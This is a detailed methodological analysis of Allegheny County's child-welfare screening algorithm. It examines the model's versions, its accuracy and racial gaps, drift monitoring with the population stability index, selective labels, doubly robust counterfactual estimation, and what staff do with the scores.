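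Records of public benefits had a similar problem. Version 1 used data on cash assistance and food stamps, but by the time the builders were working on version 2, the current data no longer matched the historical data, so they removed the benefit variables. Receiving benefits had been associated with higher scores for some families but, for 45 percent of families, with lower scores than similar families without benefits would have had. An error in the benefits data could therefore have raised some families' scores and lowered others' while leaving the average almost unchanged.

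Vaithianathan and colleagues kept a few behavioral health variables in version 2, such as whether a person had ever received a service and how many days had passed since the last one. These variables are less detailed than diagnoses, but they stay the same when an agency moves a diagnosis from one category to another. Version 2 also added birth records, which the county had only recently begun to receive, and the allegations in the current referral, which screeners had asked for. Both additions gave the county more data to monitor.

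### What version 2's accuracy figures mean

Version 2's AUC was 0.760 overall, 0.744 for Black children (95 percent confidence interval 0.728 to 0.760) and 0.774 for other children (0.756 to 0.791). If we treat the groups as independent samples, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the true AUCs were equal. The model therefore probably ranked Black children slightly less accurately, even on the records its builders chose for testing.

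How much version 2 improved on version 1 is harder to say, because version 1's published AUC, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.78, was inflated. Siblings had been split between the training and test data, so the model could predict one child's outcome more accurately after learning from a brother or sister with many of the same inputs, such as a parent's time in jail. For version 2, the builders put all the children on a referral into the same set.

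Chouldechova and colleagues' corrected AUC for version 1 was 0.74, but the county's own figure is 0.70. Version 2 therefore improved the AUC by either 0.02 or 0.06, depending on the baseline. It would look slightly worse than version 1 if compared with the original published figure. The builders also tried ordinary logistic regression, the method behind version 1, on version 2's data, and its AUC was only 0.640. That is the fairest comparison of the two methods, though not of the two tools, which used different variables.

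All the version 2 figures come from a random sample from the same years as the training data. They measure how well the model ranked families from 2010 to 2014 using complete records, not how it performed in 2019 with live queries, newer codes and the expanded reporting law.

### Version 3 and the model in use today

Version 2 is the best-documented version of the tool, but the county used it for only about eight months. The county had to update it in January 2019, roughly two months after launch, because the data available to the model had changed again. Version 3 replaced it in July. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not say which data changed in January or how version 3 differs from version 2. They refer readers to the builders' earlier documentation for a list of the latest version's variables, so the inputs are probably similar. The county does not appear to have published a methodology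 report for version 3 or the version's AUC by race.

As of October 2026, the county's web page listed the tool as still in use but did not name a version. Rittenhouse and colleagues called version 3 the most recent in April 2024, so it is probably the version the county uses now. If so, the county has used it for more than seven years. If version 3 also kept version 2's training data, the newest referral it was trained on is more than 12 years old.

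Neither of the two impact evaluations the county commissioned covers version 2. The first followed referrals through May 2018, when version 1 was still in use. The second compared the period before the tool with the period from October 27, 2019, to March 2021, when version 3 was in use, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The evaluators said the pandemic and the timing of the updates made the second study substantially harder.

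Because the model's version changed over time, Rittenhouse and colleagues used version 3 to rescore referrals going back to January 2013, so that a change in scores could not come from a new set of weights. Scores from different versions were strongly correlated, but a referral that version 3 scores at or above the important threshold of 18 might have had a lower score displayed when the call came in.

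### Why 15 percent of scores produce 24 percent of flags

Each score from 1 to 20 covers about five percent of the child-level records used to set the scale, so scores above 17 cover about 15 percent. Version 2's high-risk rule flagged a larger share of referrals, 24 percent, because each referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child. If one child scores 19 and two siblings score 8, the whole referral is high risk, even though only one of the three children has a high score.

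Suppose every referral involved two children, each with a 15 percent chance of scoring above 17. If siblings always had the same score, 15 percent of referrals would have a high score. If their scores were unrelated, the share would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. Siblings' scores are similar but not identical, so a figure between the two is what we should expect. (The referrals that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had an average of 2.3 children each, and the age condition in version 2's rule removes a few referrals.)

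A monitoring team therefore has to compare figures calculated on the same basis. An analyst who expected 15 percent of referrals to be flagged would count 60 percent more than that on the first day, even without drift. The number of flags can also rise if screeners start listing more children on each referral, even if no child's score changes.

The rules that turn scores into recommendations have changed too. Version 1 had a high-risk rule but no low-risk rule. Version 2 kept the high-risk cut-off at 18 and added the condition about the children's ages. It also introduced the low-risk rule, which at first covered only 4 percent of referrals. In October 2019, the county raised that rule's maximum score from 10 to 12 and lowered its minimum age from 12 to 7. For a family with children aged 8 and 10 and a top score of 12, staff would have seen the score and no recommendation before the change,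 and a recommendation to screen out afterward, even though the records and the model were the same.

The official descriptions of these rules differ slightly. Vaithianathan and colleagues apply the high-risk rule to referrals with a child aged 16 or younger, but the on-screen message and the county's 2024 summary both refer to children "under age 16". Rittenhouse and colleagues give the original low-risk limit as below 10, while the builders give it as below 11. An analyst reconstructing which families staff saw flagged in 2019 would need to know which version the software used, which a dated log of the rules as programmed would show.

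### Checking the inputs

An agency can check a model's inputs before outcomes are known, most easily by counting how often each field is blank. With a model like version 2, which sets many variables to zero when data are missing, the agency has to count the blanks before the software replaces them. It should also track the share of zeros in each field, because a false zero from a faulty query looks the same as a real one.

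The agency can then compare each field with its values in the training data and in recent months. If 30 percent of parents in the training data had a behavioral health record and that suddenly falls to 20 percent, someone should find out why. But version 2 has 126 variables, so checking them all can produce many false alarms. If each monthly check had a 5 percent false alarm rate, the agency would get about six a month. With a rate of one in 1,000, it would get about one every eight months. The agency can also prioritize the fields that most influence the scores.

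The most direct way to find version 1's false zeros would have been to compare the inputs at the time of the call with the same inputs a few weeks later. A few differences are normal because files change, but a field that is often zero during the call and positive a month later is probably filled by a faulty query.

The agency can also keep a fixed set of test cases, with their inputs and correct scores, and run the model on them after every software change. Every score should stay the same unless the agency meant to change the model. This tests the scoring code but not the queries that collect the data, so the agency also needs to enter invented families with known histories through the live system, as if a call had just come in.

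Rescoring old referrals from current records is not a reliable substitute, because unfounded reports disappear from the county's case system after one year and 120 days. A family's recalculated score can therefore change even when the software is working correctly.

The timing of scores needs checking as well. Allegheny's screeners were short of staff and facing more calls in late 2017, and they began sorting referrals by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some referrals in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high-risk scores when the tool was run a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county said it was lucky to catch it. The county then began tracking the time from each call to its first score and to the screening decision.

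### The population stability index

Agencies can summarize a change in the scores with the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the actual share of cases in each band, *a*, with the expected share, *e*. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) over all bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its actual share equals the expected share, and a positive amount if it is higher or lower.

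The table shows an invented example for child-level scores, with 20 percent expected in each of five bands.

| Scores | Expected | Observed | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 20% | 14% | 0.021 |
| 5–8 | 20% | 17% | 0.005 |
| 9–12 | 20% | 20% | 0.000 |
| 13–16 | 20% | 22% | 0.002 |
| 17–20 | 20% | 27% | 0.021 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.049 |

Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as a sign of stability. The index here is only half that, yet the top band has grown by about a third. If scores of 18 and above grew at the same rate, roughly a third more children would meet the threshold for the high-risk rule. Investigators would notice the extra work, but the index would not have produced a warning.

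The customary limit is also the same regardless of the number of cases. Chance alone would produce an index of at least 0.049 about 30 percent of the time with 100 children, but almost never with 1,000. The true chances are somewhat higher because siblings have similar scores. Allegheny handles about 1,000 general protective services referrals a month, most of them presumably with at least one scored child, so it could be confident that a shift like this was real. I would therefore not rely on the 0.1 limit for a tool of this kind. An agency should at least track the share of scores above its own cut-off, with a margin of error based on the number of cases.

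The index can also miss a broken field. Suppose 3 percent of children normally have a parent in jail, and a fault cuts the recorded figure to 0.3 percent. Nine-tenths of the positive records are missing, but the index for that field is only 0.06. If the recorded figure fell to zero, the formula would have no finite value, so many programs substitute a small number for the zero. An index based on the final scores could also miss the fault, because it affects few children. And if a fault raises some scores and lowers others, as a broken benefits feed could have done in version 1, the overall distribution may hardly change.

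When the scores shift, the analyst can start by checking the fixed test cases. If their scores have changed, the cause is in the scoring software. If not, the analyst can look for which fields changed and when. A sudden jump in one field on the day of a database update is probably a recording problem, which the agency should fix before it considers refitting the model. A gradual change across many fields is more likely to reflect different families or reporting habits, and the agency will need outcome data to learn whether the model still predicts well.

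## Allegheny County hotline records: measuring accuracy when decisions hide outcomes

After ruling out broken inputs, an agency has to compare scores with outcomes, but a hotline's records contain only some of the outcomes. Removal mostly follows an investigation, so if the county screens out a referral and never removes the child, it can't tell from the data whether the child was safe or was in danger that no one investigated. Because of this selective-labels problem, the builders of Allegheny's version 2 used only the 45,801 screened-in records among their 82,211.

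Some screened-out children enter foster care later, presumably because the county investigates a later report. For general protective services referrals between March 2010 and April 2014, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported removals within two years for 13 percent of screened-in children and 5 percent of screened-out children. Nobody knows what the 5 percent figure would have been if the county had investigated all the referrals.

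Researchers who study bail can work around selective labels by comparing the defendants of lenient and strict judges, because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that this method would not work in Allegheny County because screeners and supervisors work side by side and their decisions are intertwined. In early analyses, their models still performed well on screened-out referrals that were soon followed by another call and then an investigation. But families reported again that quickly are probably not typical of those the county screens out.

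### How a screening rule can change measured accuracy

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals, each about one child, and its model flags 250 as high risk. Screeners also judge each referral by what the caller tells them. The table shows how many children the county would remove if it investigated every referral.

| | Referrals | Removals if all were investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worrying call | 100 | 60 |
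| Flagged, less worrying call | 150 | 30 |
| Not flagged, worrying call | 200 | 40 |
| Not flagged, less worrying call | 550 | 20 |

At first, staff investigate only the 300 worrying calls. The county then adopts a default like Allegheny's high-risk rule, and staff also investigate every flagged referral, which brings the total number of investigations to 450. Assume that the model predicts a 60 percent risk for flagged referrals and a 20 percent risk for the rest, and that these rates are correct for the worrying calls.

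| Measure | Worrying calls only | Worrying calls and all flagged referrals | All 1,000 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Recall | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Crude AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The families and the model are the same throughout, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 when the rule changes. An analyst would probably conclude that the model had stopped working. The analyst could also mistake the fall in the observed-to-expected ratio for the effect of a policy of removing fewer children. The last column, which no real county could fill in, shows that from the start the model predicts twice as many removals as would occur among all the families it scores, even though it is perfectly calibrated on the worrying calls.

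An agency can catch this kind of false alarm by tracking the share of referrals it screens in at each score. If that share and the accuracy measures jump in the same month, a change in screening is a likely cause. The agency can also measure accuracy among similar referrals. In the example, accuracy on the 300 worrying calls never changes. Allegheny's screeners rate risk and safety before they run the tool, so the county could measure accuracy among referrals with the same rating.

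### When the score affects the outcome

A score can also change what happens to a family. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged families would have a child removed without help, and investigations lead to services that halve that number. The county then records 20 removals, so a model that correctly predicted 40 without help appears to have predicted twice as many as it should have.

Decisions about which families to investigate can also make a worthless flag look accurate. Suppose investigators would find grounds for removal in 10 percent of homes, flagged or not. If they visit every flagged family and only a fifth of the others, they will remove children from 10 percent of flagged families and 2 percent of the rest. Flagged families will then appear to have five times the risk of unflagged ones.

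Allegheny's model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which gives some protection against such self-fulfilling scores. Screeners do not decide on removals, so, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain, they cannot directly cause the predicted outcome. Investigators' findings can lead to removal, but investigators do not see the score. The protection is incomplete because a high score can still lead to an investigation that would not otherwise have happened.

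Refitting the model on newer data can make the problem worse. If services kept many flagged families together, the data will show few removals among similar families, and the refitted model will give those families lower scores. Staff may then investigate fewer of them, and the families will lose the help that had kept removals down.

### Estimating what would have happened without an investigation

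A screener deciding whether to investigate a call needs to know what is likely to happen if the county does not investigate. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate this from more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline. They called it a counterfactual risk because the county did act in many of the families' cases. They could not use removal as the outcome because the county observes it only for families under investigation, so they predicted whether someone would refer the family again within six months if the county screened out the call.

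Coston and colleagues trained two models, an "observational" model that learned from every call and a counterfactual model that learned only from screened-out calls. Testing the models was harder than training them, because no one can observe what would have happened to a screened-in family without an investigation. To account for these missing outcomes, they used a doubly robust estimator, a method from research on cause and effect.

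For every family, the estimator starts with the predicted chance of another referral if the county screens out the call. If the county screened out the call, the estimator adds a correction for the prediction's error. The correction gets more weight if the county usually investigates similar families, because the few it screened out must also represent the many it investigated.

In symbols, let *T* be 1 if the county screened the family in and 0 if it did not, and let *Y* be 1 if another referral followed and 0 if none did. Let *m* be the predicted chance of another referral after a screen-out, and π the estimated chance that the county would screen in a family with the same recorded information. The estimated outcome for each family is

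φ = *m* + (1 − *T*)(*Y* − *m*) / (1 − π)

Suppose the county screened in 75 of 100 similar families and screened out 25, and 15 of those 25 (60 percent) had another referral. Suppose also that the prediction *m* was too low, at 0.40, but π was correct at 0.75. Each screened-in family then has a φ of 0.40. Each screened-out family has a φ of 0.40 + 0.60/0.25, or 2.8, if it had another referral and 0.40 − 0.40/0.25, or −1.2, if it did not. The φ values add up to 60 over the 100 families, which gives the correct rate of 60 percent, even though 2.8 and −1.2 are not sensible probabilities for single families.

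If *m* is correct at 0.60 and π is wrong, the corrections cancel out and the answer is still 60 percent. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two estimates has to be right. If both are wrong, with *m* at 0.40 and π at 0.50, the answer is 50 percent.

An analyst can turn these values into the usual measures. The average φ among flagged families is the positive predictive value. The sum of φ among flagged families, divided by the sum among all families, is the recall. The model is calibrated if the average φ among families with similar predicted risks is close to those predictions.

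Which model appeared better depended on the test. The observational model appeared better when tested against the outcomes that occurred, and the two appeared about equal on screened-out calls alone. When tested with the doubly robust estimator, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the observational model underestimated risk because it had learned from families whom an investigation had helped.

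This result partly depends on how the test works. For a screened-in family, φ equals *m*, which comes from the counterfactual model, so the test cannot reveal errors that the model makes only on families the county investigates. Coston and colleagues also used simulated data, for which they knew every outcome. The estimator came closest to the truth there, but they had built the data to satisfy its assumptions.

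They also compared both models with what social workers later did. In predicting removal, the observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than random scores, and the counterfactual model had 0.62. In predicting whether the county accepted a case for services, the AUCs were 0.40 and 0.63. If the county had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, which is roughly the share it actually investigated, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in removal using the observational model and 27 percent using the counterfactual model. These comparisons assume that social workers judge risk well, but they do not depend on the estimator, and they also favor the counterfactual model.

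### A racial gap that depended on the test

The counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated by race when evaluated against the outcomes that occurred, but it was well calibrated for both Black and White families when evaluated with the doubly robust estimator. Coston and colleagues say the results differ because the county was more likely to intervene with Black families, which lowered their chance of another referral.

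Suppose that 40 percent of families in each of groups A and B would be referred again if left alone, and that an investigation halves this risk. The county investigates 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Then 26 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B are referred again. A model that correctly predicts a 40 percent risk without an investigation for every family has an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.65 for group A and 0.80 for group B, so it seems to overstate risk for both groups, especially group A. If the agency lowers group A's scores to compensate, they will understate the risk to those families when nobody investigates.

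On simulated data, Coston and colleagues applied a standard fairness correction that equalizes two groups' error rates on observed outcomes. Before the correction, a probability-based version of the counterfactual false negative rate, calculated with the doubly robust method, was 0.50 for both groups. Afterward, it was 0.58 for the group that received more help and 0.64 for the group that received less. They did not try the correction on the county's data, where the groups' error rates were already balanced, so these increases are not findings about Allegheny.

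### Where the estimator's assumptions are weakest

The estimator assumes that the data include everything that affected both the screening decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues had more than 1,000 variables for each call, including the types of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger, but not the caller's exact words or tone. Screeners successfully corrected for version 1's faulty scores, which suggests that they act on what they hear.

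In the example of 100 families, suppose the 75 investigated families sounded worse on the phone, and 70 percent of them would have had another referral if the county had not investigated them. The true rate for all 100 would be 67.5 percent, but the estimate would still be 60 percent. No test on the recorded data can detect this error, though an agency can repeat the calculation for several assumed gaps between investigated and screened-out families and publish the range of results.

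Every family must also have had some chance of being screened out. State law requires staff to screen in some reports, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services put at 17 percent of the total in 2015. For these reports, π is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The analyst has to leave them out, so the results apply only to reports on which staff have a choice.

Cases that staff almost always investigate are also a problem. If π is 0.98, each screened-out family counts 50 times, so a handful of families can determine the result. Under Version 1, the county had plenty of cases to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues found that staff screened in more than a quarter of referrals at every score and that supervisors overrode nearly a quarter of the "mandatory" screen-ins. If staff followed the model more closely, the county would have fewer exceptions to use in checking it.

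"Screened out" also does not mean the same thing for every family in Allegheny, because staff must visit some families before screening them out. Before the county adopted the tool, staff had to make a visit before screening out any general protective services report involving a child of six or younger. At launch, the county narrowed that rule to children of three and younger. It also requires visits in some other cases, such as a family's fourth referral in two years without an investigation. A visit may change what a family does, so an analyst should separate families screened out after a visit from those screened out by phone.

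Sometimes the county has recorded relevant information that the live model cannot use. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) studied this problem with Allegheny data in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*. The county's software could not analyze calls as they came in, and the researchers did not want race to affect the score. Developers usually drop such information from the training data, but this biases a model if the information influenced past decisions. The researchers instead used the call contents and race to estimate each family's outcome, then trained a simpler model to predict those estimates from the permitted inputs alone.

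The outcome in this study was whether the county would offer services if it investigated. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) was 0.290 with the usual method and 0.248 with the new one. A model trained to imitate screeners' decisions did worst, at 0.321, even though it could use all the information. A version of the new method without the doubly robust correction reached 0.249, so nearly all of the gain over the usual method came from using the allegations and race in training. That gain gives an agency another reason to keep race in its research data, and a reason to keep call details, even if it bars both from the score.

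### Injuries in hospital records

Hospital records cover families whose removal outcomes are hidden, because a child can arrive at an emergency room whether or not the county investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's screened-in and screened-out referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. The table gives the odds ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses, for a later visit by children whom version 2 would have flagged as high risk, compared with other children.

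| Children | Any injury | Abusive injury | Suicide | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 10 percent of unflagged children had a later injury visit, a ratio of 1.73 would mean that about 16 percent of flagged children did. With the same 10 percent rate among unflagged children, the separate ratios for Black and non-Black children would mean that 13.5 percent of flagged Black children and 17 percent of flagged non-Black children had a later injury visit.

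Childhood cancer serves as a placebo outcome because maltreatment does not cause it. If flagged children have more cancer visits, something else must differ, such as how often their families use this hospital or how easily researchers can match their records. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation between cancer and the scores, and concluded that the tool was picking out children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

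That conclusion is too strong. The overall ratio for cancer is compatible with no association, but its wide interval also includes 1.46, the ratio for abusive injury. The placebo test failed among non-Black children, whose cancer ratio of 1.68 is clearly above 1 and slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injury.

This also makes the racial difference harder to interpret. If whatever raised the cancer ratio raised the injury ratio by the same proportion, we could correct for it by dividing the injury ratio by the cancer ratio. The injury ratio would then be about 1.6 for Black children and 1.1 for non-Black children, whereas the uncorrected ratios are 1.41 and 1.89. The correction is crude and the cancer figures are imprecise, so this isn't evidence that the flag works better for Black children. But it means we can't tell from the uncorrected ratios whether the flag works worse for them.

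The injuries are an imprecise measure of maltreatment because the hospital codes include traffic accidents, falls, complications of medical procedures and side effects of prescribed drugs. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 English hospital admissions of children under five with a fracture or a head or neck injury, and found codes related to maltreatment in only 3.2 percent.

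Hospital records also miss a great deal of maltreatment, partly because neglect often leaves no injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70 percent of the children studied had no documented injury before their maltreatment diagnosis. Detection also depends on the hospital. *Recognition of child maltreatment in emergency departments in Europe* surveyed 185 emergency departments. Only 28.6 percent reported using a screening tool for maltreatment, and nearly half of those used it only when staff already suspected something. If a local hospital introduced such a tool, recorded abuse could rise even if the number of abused children stayed the same.

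Billing records are even weaker. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that used only insurance claims to predict which children would receive a maltreatment diagnosis. The model identified 98.5 percent of these children but also flagged about nine in ten of the others.

Hospital records do not remove the feedback problem either. An investigation may prevent an injury, and a foster parent may take a child to the doctor more readily than a parent who fears another report. An agency should therefore compare injury rates separately for screened-in and screened-out children, as well as for the two groups combined.

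### Choosing outcomes to monitor

An agency can run several imperfect checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

| Check | Children it covers | Approximate wait | What could mislead the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Mostly those investigated | Two years | Changes in screening or removal policy |
| New referral after a screen-out | Those screened out | Six months | Repeated calls about the same dispute, or closer watching of some families |
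| Random review of low-score cases | Any the agency samples | Weeks | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Hospital injury visits | Nearly all, if they use the linked hospital | A year or more | Accidents, missed abuse and differences in hospital use |

New referrals are quick to count but too common to be a good sign of danger on their own. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services data, 53 percent of screened-out children had another referral within two years. It would be more useful to count only new referrals that lead to a removal or an open case, grouped by the score at the original screen-out. If the scores still work, the share of children with such a referral should rise with the score. Because referral rates differ so much by race, a racial gap in new referrals does not by itself show that the scores are unfair.

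Random review is most useful for low-score referrals that staff screened out, since the agency learns least about those families. The agency should draw the files at random rather than let managers pick them, and reviewers should not see the scores. If reviewers find no serious mistakes in 100 files, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3 percent. If they find none in 300, it could be as high as about 1 percent.

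Visiting a random sample of families would reveal more than reading their files, and analysts could use the known probability of investigation in the estimator. But it would impose investigations on families whom staff saw no reason to visit. A county could limit random selection to borderline referrals, for which staff would find either decision reasonable, but it could not ethically leave children in apparent danger to test the model.

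An annual comparison using linked health records is realistic. Each time, the agency should publish the injury rates at each score for each racial group, as well as the odds ratios, and repeat the cancer comparison. It should also note any change in hospital coding or screening.

Deaths and near-deaths matter most but are too rare to track as a rate. Among the children in referrals that Allegheny received between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after the call, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The county had screened out ten of those referrals. In Vaithianathan and colleagues' analysis of version 2, each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.07 more such events per 1,000 children. The difference across the whole scale, from 1 to 20, is between one and two per 1,000, so the model could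 deteriorate badly before the count of deaths showed it. An agency should still check whether each child who died had a low score or a screened-out call, because a single case can reveal a missing record or a broken input.

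## Allegheny and Colorado: what workers do with scores and how racial gaps change

A risk score affects a family only if it changes what staff do. Even when a model has sound inputs and good calibration, its effect on families can change because staff follow it more or less often, or more for some families than for others.

Suppose a county flags 240 referrals in a month, half involving Black children and half involving White children, and staff investigate 146 of them, or 61 percent. They could have investigated 73 in each group, or 84 involving Black children and 62 involving White children. The scores and the overall rate are the same in both cases, so the county can tell them apart only by breaking its decisions down by race.

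### The first Allegheny evaluation

To evaluate version 1 for Allegheny County, Stanford University researchers Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services said the county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons.

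The evaluators counted a screen-in as accurate if investigators opened a case or someone referred the child again within two months. The share of accurate screen-ins rose after the launch. Part of that gain faded during the 18 months of follow-up, more for Black children than for White children. An evaluation that stopped after a few months would have shown a larger and more equal benefit than the full follow-up did.

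Before the launch, investigators opened cases for a larger share of the Black children they investigated than of the White children. That gap narrowed, mainly because investigators opened more cases for White children. NCCPR's *No, you can't use predictive analytics to reduce racial bias in child welfare* (2019) objected that the county was claiming success for drawing more White children into the system rather than drawing in fewer children of color. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether the additional White families needed help, which can't be determined from the size of the gap. A county should therefore publish each group's rate as well as the gap.

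The county had also hoped that screeners would become more consistent with one another, but the evaluators found no sign of this. Only 11 screeners had handled enough referrals in both periods, so the study could have detected only a very large change. At the launch, the county also began having screeners recommend a decision to the supervisor, whereas before they had mostly gathered information. This new role may have added variation that hid any effect of the tool.

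Staff often disagreed with the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they screened in 61 percent of referrals in the "mandatory" range, 47 percent of other high-risk referrals, 42 percent of medium-risk referrals and 31 percent of low-risk referrals. The mandatory label therefore raised the screen-in rate by at most 14 percentage points, and presumably by less, because the families in that range were also more worrying.

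### The second evaluation

In the second phase, which the county summarized in 2023, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared children from the same earlier period with about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021. After adjusting for differences between the children, they found that the chance that staff would screen in a discretionary referral was two percentage points higher in the later period. This chance rose for high-scoring children and fell for low-scoring ones, as the county intended.

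The chance that an investigation would lead to an open case fell by 20 percent. Case openings also fell by 18.4 percent among reports that the law requires the county to investigate, where the tool plays no part. If the same forces affected both groups, they explain nearly all of the decline, leaving a drop of only about 2 percent that could reflect a failure of the tool to identify reports that needed action.

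The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that the racial gap shrank by 32 percent in investigations, 92 percent in case openings, and 100 percent in removals within six months. Only the result for case openings was statistically significant, so chance could explain the changes in investigations and removals.

The study also didn't cover the three years between its two periods, so it can't show whether the gaps narrowed steadily or narrowed quickly and then began to widen again.

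### Racial gaps at the same score

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan studied those missing years. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and disclose interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. The 2024 version of the study covers 79,725 discretionary referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent.

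Some of the gap reflects differences between the referrals, so the researchers also compared referrals with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and ages. In this comparison, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool was introduced and shrank by 3.1 points, or 48 percent, afterward. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, the gap was 9.2 points and shrank by 6.0 points.

In the yearly figures, the overall racial gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, which the average does not show. The reduction lasted only among the highest scores, where investigation is the default. The default may therefore matter more than the score. A county that kept the model but dropped the default could lose much of the reduction, and no check of the model's accuracy would detect the loss.

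Rittenhouse and colleagues published a newer version in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026, with the same 48 percent reduction in the removal gap. Some estimates are smaller than in the 2023 draft, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services was still quoting in April 2024. The draft found that the tool had cut the screening gap by 83 percent for the highest-risk referrals and the removal gap by 73 percent. The published figures are 65 percent and 48 percent, partly because the later versions count removals among all referrals and not only investigated ones. The 48 percent estimate is uncertain. It equals 1.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from no reduction to about 3.5 points, which would be the whole gap.

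The researchers also argue that decisions improved for both groups. The share of referrals that staff screened out and that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent for White children and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent for Black children. But this measure is biased in the tool's favor, because a referral that staff screen in can't count as a missed case. Investigating more high-scoring families therefore lowers the number of misses even if the investigations help nobody.

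Unlike the Stanford evaluators, Rittenhouse and colleagues found more consistency after the launch, when the racial gap in screening varied less among 29 screeners. But they included anyone with at least 20 calls in each period. For a screener with ten calls about Black children and ten about White children, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 20 points, so some of the early differences between screeners may have been noise.

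The data end in September 2019, less than three months after the county started using version 3. The best evidence on racial gaps in Allegheny is therefore mostly about models the county has replaced.

### What the score alone would have done

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with those the county would have made by following the score alone. The score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the screen-in rates for Black and White children, while the gap in the actual decisions was 9 points. An Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website reported the team's findings that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation in its first years, and that workers disagreed with the scores about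 a third of the time.

County officials replied that workers can always override the tool. The county never meant to use the tool without people, so Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical. It is still useful for monitoring. If staff become busier or less experienced and accept more of the scores, the county's decisions will move toward those of the score alone, and the racial gap will move toward about 20 points.

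In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023), researchers from the ACLU and its collaborators, argued that several design choices the tool's developers had treated as technical were really policy decisions. One was to give a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. Another was to use variables that record whether a person has ever been in jail or used certain services. Such a record stays with a parent permanently, and records of behavioral health services can count against parents with disabilities.

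The study by Rittenhouse and colleagues supports the concern about household scores, though they did not set out to test it. They note that referrals involving Black children tend to include more children. In the earlier example, which treats siblings' scores as unrelated, the share of households with a high score would rise from 28 percent with two children to 39 percent with three. The real increase would be smaller because siblings' scores are related, but having more children per referral can still create a racial gap in flags even if individual Black and White children have the same scores.

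The county told the Associated Press in 2023 that disability data help predict removal and that it had dropped some of these variables in updates to the tool. Better prediction does not resolve the ACLU's objection about fairness, because a variable can improve predictions and still penalize parents for having sought treatment. The county could measure this effect by scoring the same families with and without the behavioral health variables and comparing how many cross the threshold. Grimon and Mills report that the developers of a similar tool in Colorado left out disability, race and ethnicity.

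### How all these findings can be true

The studies compare the tool with different alternatives. The Stanford evaluators and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, and the ACLU's researchers compared the tool with a different design that the county could have chosen.

Suppose that 60 percent of referrals involving Black children and 40 percent of those involving White children score in the upper half of the scale. Before the county introduces the score, staff investigate 60 percent of upper-half referrals involving Black children and 50 percent of those involving White children. In the lower half, they investigate 40 percent of referrals involving Black children and 35 percent of those involving White children. After the county introduces the score, they investigate 60 percent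 of upper-half referrals and 35 percent of lower-half referrals in both groups. A county that followed the score alone would investigate every upper-half referral and no others.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the score | 52% | 41% | 11 points |
| Staff with the score | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| The score alone | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

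In this example, the score reduces the racial gap in staff decisions, and staff keep the gap far below what the score alone would produce. NCCPR's objection also applies, since most of the reduction comes from investigating more White families.

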